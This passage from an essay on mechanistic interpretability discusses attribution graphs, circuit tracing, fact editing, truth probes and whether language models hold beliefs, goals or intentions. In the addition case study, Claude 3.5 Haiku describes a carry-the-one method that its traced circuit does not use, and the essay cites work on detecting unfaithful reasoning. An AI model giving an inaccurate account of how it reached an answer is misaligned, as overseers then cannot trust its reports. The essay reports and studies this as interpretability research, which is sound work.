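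Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about what features represent and more about how reliably changing a feature changes the output. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs after trials without fully understanding how they work. The comparison is reasonable for many purposes, but a trial supports using a drug only in patients like those who took part, and Joshi and colleagues apply the same limit to evidence from interventions. An alarm that relies on a feature to flag untested kinds of requests therefore needs further support, which a correct account of what the feature represents could provide.

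## Evidence from traced circuits

Steering sets a state to a value a researcher chose, so it does not show how the model gets from question to answer without interference. Researchers trace circuits to find out which states strengthened which others on the way to a particular output. If a state that represents Dallas leads to one that represents Texas, and that state leads to "Austin", the middle state's content looks like a step in working out the answer. This would make Claim 4 more plausible than it was for any single feature.

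### How researchers build an attribution graph

The most detailed circuits for large models come from attribution graphs, which researchers draw for one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's multi-layer perceptrons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. It receives what goes into a perceptron block and tries to reproduce what comes out, using only a few active features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ is

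$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

This replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The adjusted version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its features also affect one another in a simple way. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is

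$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature with activation 6 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 3 units to its target, and the target's input is the sum of all such contributions.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour than the full graph did.

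The steps so far don't depend on what any feature represents. In the next step, researchers read the passages that activate each feature, look at the words it promotes and write a label. They also merge features into groups. On a prompt that called for an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different ways, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Judgements about what features represent therefore determine which features are merged into a single node in the published diagrams, as well as how the nodes are labelled.

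Finally, the researchers suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured these effects, so a successful prediction is evidence. Some of the agreement is automatic, however, because their way of intervening guarantees that features before a chosen layer change as the graph's direct connections predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

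### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The graph for Haiku's completion of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contained two routes to "Austin". "Dallas" features promoted "Austin" through "Texas" features and also directly, as they might if Haiku were recalling a similar sentence without identifying the state. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

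Without labels for what the groups represent, the account would be that group A is active at the word "Dallas" and strengthens group B, and that groups B and C both strengthen group D, which promotes "Austin". This version predicts just as well as the labelled one which groups weaken when A is suppressed.

Lindsey and colleagues then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" features from the new one, the model answered "Sacramento". Someone who could not read the labels might have guessed even this result by matching the two graphs. The "California" features have the same position in the Oakland graph as the "Texas" features have in the Dallas graph, and they lead to "Sacramento" there.

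The unlabelled account doesn't help predict what the model will do with a prompt that nobody has traced. If group B represents Texas, it should also be active when the prompt mentions Houston, and the swap with California should change the model's answer for the state's largest city from Houston to Los Angeles. Anyone who knows some geography can make these predictions from the label, but without it a researcher would have to draw new graphs. The predictions could fail, because one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in the state and might not contribute to the answer to a question about rivers.

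### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to reach the end of that line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense. The "rabbit" features promoted the final word and also helped to produce "like" earlier in the line.

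An unlabelled graph would show one group of features at the line break strengthening a second group partway through the line and a third at the end. A reader could predict from it that suppressing the first group makes "rabbit" less likely, but not what the model would write instead, because the graph covers only the words of this line. If the features represent the word the line will end with, the model should be able to write a suitable line for any word whose features researchers inject. In tests on 25 poems with features for "green" and "rabbit", the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a line that ended with "gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line suits the poem but doesn't rhyme, so the injected features seem to set the final word rather than a sound to rhyme with.

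Lindsey and colleagues also list a line ending with "a timid hare" as a success for "rabbit". It counts as a failure if the features represent the word "rabbit" rather than the animal. A larger experiment could compare how often injecting "rabbit" leads to "hare" or "bunny", which are close in meaning, with how often it leads to "habit", which is close in sound.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always plan or the transcoder misses some plans. Finding these features does not settle whether planning in this sense amounts to intending.

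### Adding two numbers

Haiku used several paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer and activated a feature for sums near 92. Another computed the last digit. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated features for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths produced the answer 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

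Without labels, the graph doesn't contradict this explanation, because a list of numbered connections doesn't show whether the model carried a digit. Only the labels show that the model misdescribed its method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected parts of a model's written reasoning to look for similar mismatches.

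The labels are unusually reliable here because the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues say they made many mistakes when they labelled the same features from ordinary text. For example, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed. Interventions can also mislead. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to itself.

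Some facts about the circuit have an explanation that does not involve content. Let $p(x,y)$ be the input to a feature that adds one contribution from each number and becomes active when the total is positive. Then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4),$$

since both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, so the model needs something in between, such as the feature for 6 and 9.

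The feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. The number 1959 isn't in the text, so a rule about which digits appear in the input would miss this case, but the description "adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" covers it. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Of the three cases, this seems to me the best evidence that a content description captures a regularity that a rule about strings misses.

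The feature can also play different roles. On the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3", features for adding 4 and 5 made the model more likely to output "9", but they also fed into features that used 9 as an intermediate result, and the model answered 27. If they had only promoted the word "9" as an output, they would not have contributed to the multiplication.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but warn that these are a biased sample. Even in the case studies, the highlighted mechanism is a small fraction of what the model was doing.

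Ameisen and colleagues give more precise figures, many of them for a smaller research model with 18 layers:

- The replacement model, without corrections for errors, chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test used prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.
- The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.
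- In one example graph, about 39 per cent of the influence on the output originated in error nodes, which have no label and no inputs to trace.
- When the researchers changed a state in both the original and the adjusted replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

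The parts missing from a graph can contain the reason for the model's answer. When the model was given a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that features for option B led to the answer "B". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention patterns, which the method takes as given. If the mushroom model had to choose the safe species from a list, its graph might leave out the role of poison in the same way.

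Features can also be narrower than the labels researchers want to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. The label "say *during*" therefore describes a group of features that the researchers put together.

The transcoder may even reach the right output by the wrong steps. In one comparison, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides any interaction between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features in later layers. In a 2026 post cited by *Circuit-Diff* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues argue that training favors unfaithful circuits in cross-layer transcoders. The sparsity penalty may be one reason, since it is smaller for a single early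 feature that writes to many layers than for a chain of active features.

Later work has dealt with part of the problem of attention. In 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. How strongly one token attends to another depends on a score that, leaving out errors and constant terms, has the form

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\, \big(d_m^{\top} W d_n\big).$$

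Here $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the activations of features at the two tokens, $d_m$ and $d_n$ are those features' directions, and $W$ is a matrix from the attention component. A large term identifies a pair of features that made the model attend to that token. The analysis is complex because a hundred active features at each token make 10,000 pairs.

Other researchers can now build their own graphs with *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and tracing circuits with them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma model that reads images as well as text, but human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. So even in the newer work, assigning content to internal states often depends on people's judgement.

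### From one prompt to others

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but a content-level generalisation must hold for many. Haiku's circuits for finding the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese provide some evidence on this. Lindsey and colleagues placed 27 features in groups they considered shared between languages. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. When the researchers replaced features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave an opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. The description "finding the opposite of a size" therefore covered all three prompts better than any list of the most influential features.

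Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, discuss the universality hypothesis, which is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They think efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed if it were false. That seems too strong, since an account of one widely used model would be valuable even if no other model worked the same way.

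The hypothesis has some support outside language. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in three image-generating models. In all three, influence shifted from the text to the image as generation went on, though the timing differed. In one model, researchers used the traced circuits to choose features for overriding an object's usual colour. This worked more often than choosing features that were merely active together, but it still destroyed the object in a third of cases.

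In the best-known test of whether a circuit generalises, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied in 2022 how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the separate units within its attention components. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to stop the final heads from attending to "John", so those heads copy "Mary" to the output. Some heads reduce the model's preference for "Mary", and backup heads copy the name when researchers switch off the main copying heads. With the other heads replaced by their average outputs, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

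The researchers called the task indirect object identification, but their algorithm finds the name that occurs only once and uses no information about who gives or receives. In 2024, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested prompts in which the indirect object is not the name that occurs only once, such as prompts that repeat both names. The algorithm should fail on these, but the circuit still favoured the right name. It used the same heads with some additional connections, so in this case the list of components generalised better than the description of what they did. Nainani and colleagues also found a further mechanism that explained the circuit's success.

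Some of these heads also serve other tasks. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found in 2023 that GPT-2 Medium uses largely the same heads to identify the indirect object and to answer questions about the colours of objects on a table. About 78 per cent of the heads in the two circuits overlapped. The label "name mover" would therefore be too narrow for a head that also copies colours.

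The 87 per cent figure depends on how the test was done. Researchers can replace a head's output with an average or with its output on another prompt, and they can cut whole heads or single connections. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues found that such scores are highly sensitive to these choices, which, as Ameisen and colleagues note, can seem insignificant. A high score therefore means little unless researchers report exactly what they did to the rest of the network.

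### Training models to have simpler circuits

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did without a replacement model by training transformers that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced most of a network's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple programming tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

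In one task, a model had to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. Labeling what the neurons represent adds little to the explanation of a circuit this small, because a programmer could describe the whole process in terms of characters.

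The circuit for closing nested lists provides a better test of content. The model has to track how many brackets are open. It appears to represent this depth, but it computes the value by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. "Density of opening brackets" is therefore a more accurate label than "depth", and it predicts an error that "depth" would not. Extra text should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed that they could cause this error.

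These models were small and could do only a narrow range of tasks. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and their results on explaining ordinary models were preliminary. The study shows that networks can have circuits with short, accurate descriptions, but large models trained in the usual way may not have circuits that simple.

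### Several kinds of understanding at once

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about features and circuits are evidence of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three kinds by what the model connects.

A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions in several languages and to photographs. A model with state-of-the-world understanding also connects features into facts, and may update those facts as the situation changes. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that produces many facts from one rule, so the model no longer has to memorise them.

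Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues, and later Neel Nanda and colleagues, used probes to read the positions of the discs from its activations. When they changed the internal state for a disc, the network proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. Changing one disc can affect which moves are legal in several directions, so describing the board is a much shorter way to predict the results than listing the effects on individual moves.

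Beckmann and Queloz's example of principled understanding is the network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 by rotating around a circle. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. At several points in training, Nanda and colleagues switched off either the rotation circuit or everything else. They found that the circuit had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that the sudden improvement came when training removed those answers.

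A sceptic could accept all this and reply that "understanding" is a name for compression and generalisation. Beckmann and Queloz would partly agree, since they define understanding by what such an organisation lets a system do. Their argument supports claim 4 more strongly where the model's success depends on the connection between its states and some subject matter, as in Othello, than where a circuit merely works on many inputs. They treat a circuit that completes any repeated token sequence as a step towards principled understanding, not an example of it. Haiku's addition is harder to classify because it combines estimates of size with a memorised table for single digits.

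Beckmann and Queloz also point out that the more sophisticated mechanisms do not replace the simpler ones. In the last moves of a game, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then. For them, the useful question is which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, not whether language models in general understand. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt they investigated. When Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path led from Jordan to basketball, while another promoted sports in general because the prompt contained the word "sport".

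When several paths can each produce the same behaviour, it is harder to explain that behaviour with a single generalisation about content. Suppose the mushroom model warns whenever the total support for a warning exceeds 3. On a description of a death cap, a path through component 4,117 contributes 4 units, and a path that responds to the phrase "sac at the base" contributes another 4, so either is enough to trigger the warning. The warning is therefore overdetermined, which the exclusion argument assumed is unusual for behaviour, although the two causes here are separate mechanisms in the network rather than a content and its physical basis. If a researcher suppressed component 4,117, the model would still warn, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the component does nothing.

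A child's description without the phrase would show that the component can produce a warning by itself. A description of a harmless species with a sac at its base would activate only the other path, so the model would warn against a mushroom it represented as safe. The claim that the model warns against whatever it represents as dangerous might therefore be accurate for most prompts but wrongly explain this warning.

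## Evidence on beliefs, goals and intentions

People usually explain one another's actions by what they believe and want. For example, a woman throws away a mushroom because she believes it is poisonous and does not want to be ill. Beliefs and desires are about whole states of affairs, such as the mushroom being poisonous, but most of the features that researchers have found in language models represent single concepts, such as Texas, spider or rabbit. To explain a model's behaviour in the way people explain one another's, researchers would have to find states more like beliefs, goals and intentions.

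### What a log of active concepts leaves out

Component 4,117 could be strongly active in each of these cases:

- The model judges that the mushroom a user describes is a death cap.
- A user worries that a supermarket button mushroom is poisonous, and the model considers the worry unfounded.
- The model quotes an old guide that wrongly condemns an edible species.
- The model writes a scene in which a character serves a poisoned stew.

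Much the same features might be active in all four cases, but only the first would justify saying that the model believes a real mushroom in front of the user is poisonous.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls the search for active concepts "conceptual interpretability". He argues that researchers also need "propositional interpretability", which describes a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as "this mushroom is poisonous". Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify the proposition, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude must also be identified, because a system that represents members of some group as often being denied loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

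Chalmers sets researchers the long-term challenge of "thought logging", or recording a system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. A sparse autoencoder could supply part of such a log. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million components, with only about 100 active at a time. But a list of active components does not show how the concepts fit together. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy, Maria in Peru, Tom in Norway and Aisha in Japan. The log would contain four names and four countries, and all 24 ways of pairing them would fit it equally.

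Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) built probes that recover which name a model pairs with which country. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. One probe finds names and another finds countries. A third tests whether a name and a country belong together, using values that their activations share in what the researchers call a binding subspace. The output is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Chalmers considers this suggestive but still highly regimented, because the researchers must decide in advance what kinds of proposition to look for. The probes also don't show whether the model believes the propositions, since it might represent that Greg lives in Italy only as part of a story.

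*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a newer method, activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Because the answers are sentences, researchers don't have to list the possible propositions beforehand. However, an oracle is itself a capable language model. If it reports that the mushroom model believes the species is deadly, it might have read only the species from the activations and supplied the fact about toxicity itself.

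Many people doubt that language models have minds, and Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by using a broader notion of attitude. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal without believing or wanting anything in the ordinary sense. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those a system has all the time, as people believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. A network would encode the first kind in its activations and the second in its weights. Whether anything in a network's weights corresponds to a single belief of the second kind is an older question.

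### Whether a network stores separate beliefs

William Ramsey, who later posed the job description challenge, argued with Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon in 1990 that ordinary psychology treats beliefs as separate enough for one of them, and not another, to cause an action, and that some neural networks contain nothing separate in this way. In their example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes that she can do both at her office. She goes to the office. Either reason would have been enough, but perhaps only the e-mail made her go that day.

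Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. They then trained a second network on the same statements and one more, "Fish have eggs". The extra information was not in any particular place, because weights throughout the second network differed from those in the first. It seemed to make no sense to ask which stored belief had caused a given answer, since all the stored information took part in every answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as ordinary psychology conceives of them.

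In 2022, as part of work on editing facts in language models, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-J, an open language model, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the last step before the output, multi-layer perceptrons in the middle layers mattered most. Meng and colleagues proposed that these perceptrons work as a memory, in which a pattern for the subject (the key) retrieves a pattern for its properties (the value).

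To move the tower to Rome, they calculated a value $v^*$ that leads to "Rome" and changed one weight matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ shows that the new matrix returns exactly $v^*$ for the Eiffel Tower. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction $r$ of the same change:

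$$r = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

If a subject's key does not overlap with the tower's in this sense, $r$ is 0 and the edit does not affect that subject. If $r$ is 0.1, the subject's value shifts by a tenth of the change.

The formula reveals a gap in the argument from distributed storage, because information can be distributed across the weights and still have separable effects. The edit may change every number in the matrix, so the new fact is as spread out as "Fish have eggs" was, yet it can barely affect how other facts are retrieved. The 1990 network had only four hidden units, which cannot hold more than four perpendicular patterns, so interference between its 16 statements was hard to avoid. A language model has thousands of dimensions in each layer, although it also has far more facts to store.

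Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses these experiments to argue that some language models have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. A system with explicit knowledge of a rule looks the rule up, and a system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as if it followed it. Davies wanted a notion between the two, and set three conditions:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
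- **Causal systematicity:** one internal component, a causal common factor, handles all the cases that share a pattern of meaning.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs with that pattern share a property that brings the component into play.

Budding illustrates the second condition with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might store each sentence separately, or it might use one component for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Both versions give the same answers, but changing a component would alter one answer in the first and all the Eiffel Tower answers in the second. The edits to GPT-J mostly had the second kind of effect, since they usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left the model's answers about other subjects unchanged.

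Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations could meet the third condition. The pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no single property that could engage the same component. Budding replies that it is enough for similar inputs to have similar patterns, because this guides them towards similar processing. But a network can process two similar patterns quite differently, so her case depends mainly on the edits.

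She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other layers worked about as well as edits where tracing had located the fact. A successful edit may therefore override an association stored elsewhere, so it does not show that the original fact was a separate item. The edits also fail to affect some cases that a belief should cover. Chalmers mentions that after an edit relocates the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not lead to "The Eiffel Tower". He also reports that the method handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The component seems to carry something narrower than the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, perhaps a link from certain words for the tower to a city.

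Even a perfect edit would not fully answer the question about Alice, which concerns what caused one action. Suppose the mushroom model stores the facts that death caps are poisonous and that the local market bans them, and it tells a stallholder not to sell one. Researchers could erase each fact separately and ask again. If the advice disappeared only when they erased the fact about poison, that fact would be what mattered on this occasion. Distributed storage does not rule out this result, so the 1990 argument does not show in advance that language models lack separable beliefs. It does identify an experiment that anyone who explains an output by a particular stored belief ought to do.

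The philosopher Gareth Evans argued against calling tacit knowledge belief because it serves one kind of purpose, whereas a belief can lead to many different actions, as in Ludwig's example of the insult. Budding sets this debate aside because she is interested in the causal structure, not in whether it should be called "knowledge". But the difference matters for the mushroom model, because a single component that handled every question about eating death caps could meet Davies's condition for tacit knowledge and still have no effect on the advice to the novelist.

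### Looking for a direction of truth

A belief also involves taking something to be true, so several groups have looked inside language models for a state that separates what the model accepts from what it rejects. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that such a state should meet before researchers call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it should generally mark true statements as true, at least where the system could be expected to know.
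- **Coherence:** its verdicts should fit together, so that it does not accept both a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the system should rely on it when producing output.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tested for something like the first condition in 2023. They gave a model true and false statements and trained a probe to distinguish them using only the model's activations. The probe did well on statements like those it was trained on, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed when the statements contained "not". A probe that detects truth should also work on "Rome is not the capital of France", so this one was probably detecting something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

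Lennart Bürger and colleagues later explained how this can happen. In their account, truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of the activations, and not a single direction. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, leaving out whatever else the activations encode,

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

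where $\mu$ is an average for the subject matter, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. Suppose for simplicity that the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. On affirmative statements, both components rise and fall with truth, so a probe trained only on those will look along their sum. The table shows what it then reports.

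| Statement | Along $t_G$ | Along $t_P$ | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The probe classifies the first two statements correctly but can't tell true from false in the last two. If $t_P$ were longer than $t_G$, it would get the negated statements backwards.

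In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that such a subspace resembles human belief, because a person would be unlikely to have a direction of truth that goes unused or serves only a small range of cases. The table suggests a more sympathetic reading, because the second direction is positive whenever the claim without its "not" is true. In the last row, the model would therefore represent both that Paris is the capital of France and that the sentence denying it is false, and anyone who understands the sentence has to keep track of both.

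Other results on whether models represent truth consistently are mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that large models separate true from false statements along a direction in their activations, that probes trained on one set of statements often work on another, and that moving the activations along this direction can make a model treat a false statement as true. In 2025, Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported that not every model has a consistent truth direction but that more capable ones tend to, particularly under negation. Also in 2025, Patrick Haller and colleagues found that the separation between true and false statements broke down as the wording became less like the models' training text, even when the meaning stayed the same. This counts against uniformity, because people who believe a fact usually still believe it when it is phrased oddly.

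*MIT Technology Review* reported in January 2026 that researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude seemed to use different mechanisms to agree that bananas are yellow and to deny that they are red. One part of the model supplied the colour of bananas, and another dealt with whether the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If the two are independent, editing the colour might leave the verdict on the statement unchanged, and it would then be misleading to explain both answers by a single belief about bananas. The observation doesn't show that they are independent, since the mechanism for evaluating statements could still use the stored colour. Researchers could test this by changing the stored colour to red and asking for both answers again.

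Even a probe that handled all these cases might be tracking something other than truth. Friedman and Duede suggest that "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" might fit the labels in the test data nearly as well. They cite Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game from lists of moves, where probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the current player or the opponent. Truth and its alternatives would give different labels only to statements that experts get wrong. Suppose every guide lists a mushroom as edible, but the prompt includes a laboratory report of a deadly toxin in it. A state that represents what the model treats as true should change when the report is added, while one that represents the view of most guides should not.

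The use condition has been the hardest to meet, because a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide some evidence of use, but only in the narrow task of judging whether statements are true. Levinstein, who helped write the four conditions, and Goldstein still consider the evidence on whether language models have beliefs inconclusive.

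### From beliefs to goals

Researchers can train a truth probe because they already know which statements are true. Nobody has a comparable list of a model's goals, and Chalmers points out that probing and fact editing therefore don't obviously extend to goals. A goal and a belief can also have the same content. Suppose the mushroom model is running as an assistant that can phone a poison centre, and one of its features has the content "the user is safe". That feature might represent a belief that the user is safe or a goal of making the user safe.

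Researchers could use an intervention to distinguish a belief that the user is safe from a goal of keeping the user safe, because suppressing them should have opposite effects. Suppressing the belief should make the assistant warn the user more and perhaps phone for help, while suppressing the goal should make it warn less. These predictions rely on the principle that a system acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Chalmers considers some version of this principle part of what it is to believe and desire, which is why attributing these states helps people predict actions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that language models do have desires, list eight features typical of desire, including having one's attention drawn to information about the thing wanted and being disposed to believe that it is good. On their account, a system has a desire if it has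 enough of these features, so no single intervention could settle whether a model has one.

Intentions are more promising for mechanistic work, since researchers have found states that seem to specify an output before it occurs. Iwan Williams, in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, examines two kinds. Output features are features in a traced circuit that affect which tokens the model will write, such as those for "rabbit" in the rhyming couplet. Function vectors represent tasks. If a prompt lists several words, each followed by its opposite, the model will give the opposite of the next word. Eric Todd and colleagues found the attention heads with the most influence on such a task and added up their average outputs:

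$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}_j$$

Here $A$ is the set of influential heads and $\bar{a}_j$ is the average output of head $j$ over prompts that demonstrate the task. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

Williams compares both kinds of state with an account of intention derived from the philosopher Michael Bratman. As Friedman and Duede report, his verdicts are:

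- **Directive function.** An intention has the function of making the world fit its content, either because it was selected for doing so or because that is its contribution to the system. Williams thinks that both kinds of state plausibly meet this condition in some models.
- **Distance in time.** An intention can concern something in the future. Both kinds of state can concern tokens at least ten positions ahead, which suggests that longer distances are possible, though ten tokens is only part of a sentence.
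- **Abstraction.** Someone can intend to buy a present without having chosen one. Williams judges that both kinds of state can have abstract content that many outputs would satisfy.
- **Commitment.** An intention ends deliberation, resists reconsideration and has to fit with the agent's other intentions. Here the evidence is weaker. In the rhyming experiments, a word the model did not choose could still influence how it wrote the line.
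- **Planning.** Intentions belong to a system of plans in which they constrain one another. Function vectors and output features do this to some extent, but they do not fully exclude rivals.

He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are so in a different sense from human ones.

Friedman and Duede think the evidence against commitment is less clear than this. People often keep a second plan in mind while carrying out the first, and carry out the first in ways that would let them switch. An unchosen word that still affects the line might be a fallback of this kind. But two words could also be active because the model hasn't yet settled on either. To tell these apart, researchers could wait until the model is halfway through the line and then forbid the planned word. If the other word was a fallback, the line so far should suit it better than a line written when no second word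 was active, and the model should be able to finish sensibly. Researchers could also slightly strengthen the other word at different moments. Once the model has committed to a word, its choice should withstand small changes that would have been enough to determine it earlier.

### Whether to look inside or at behaviour

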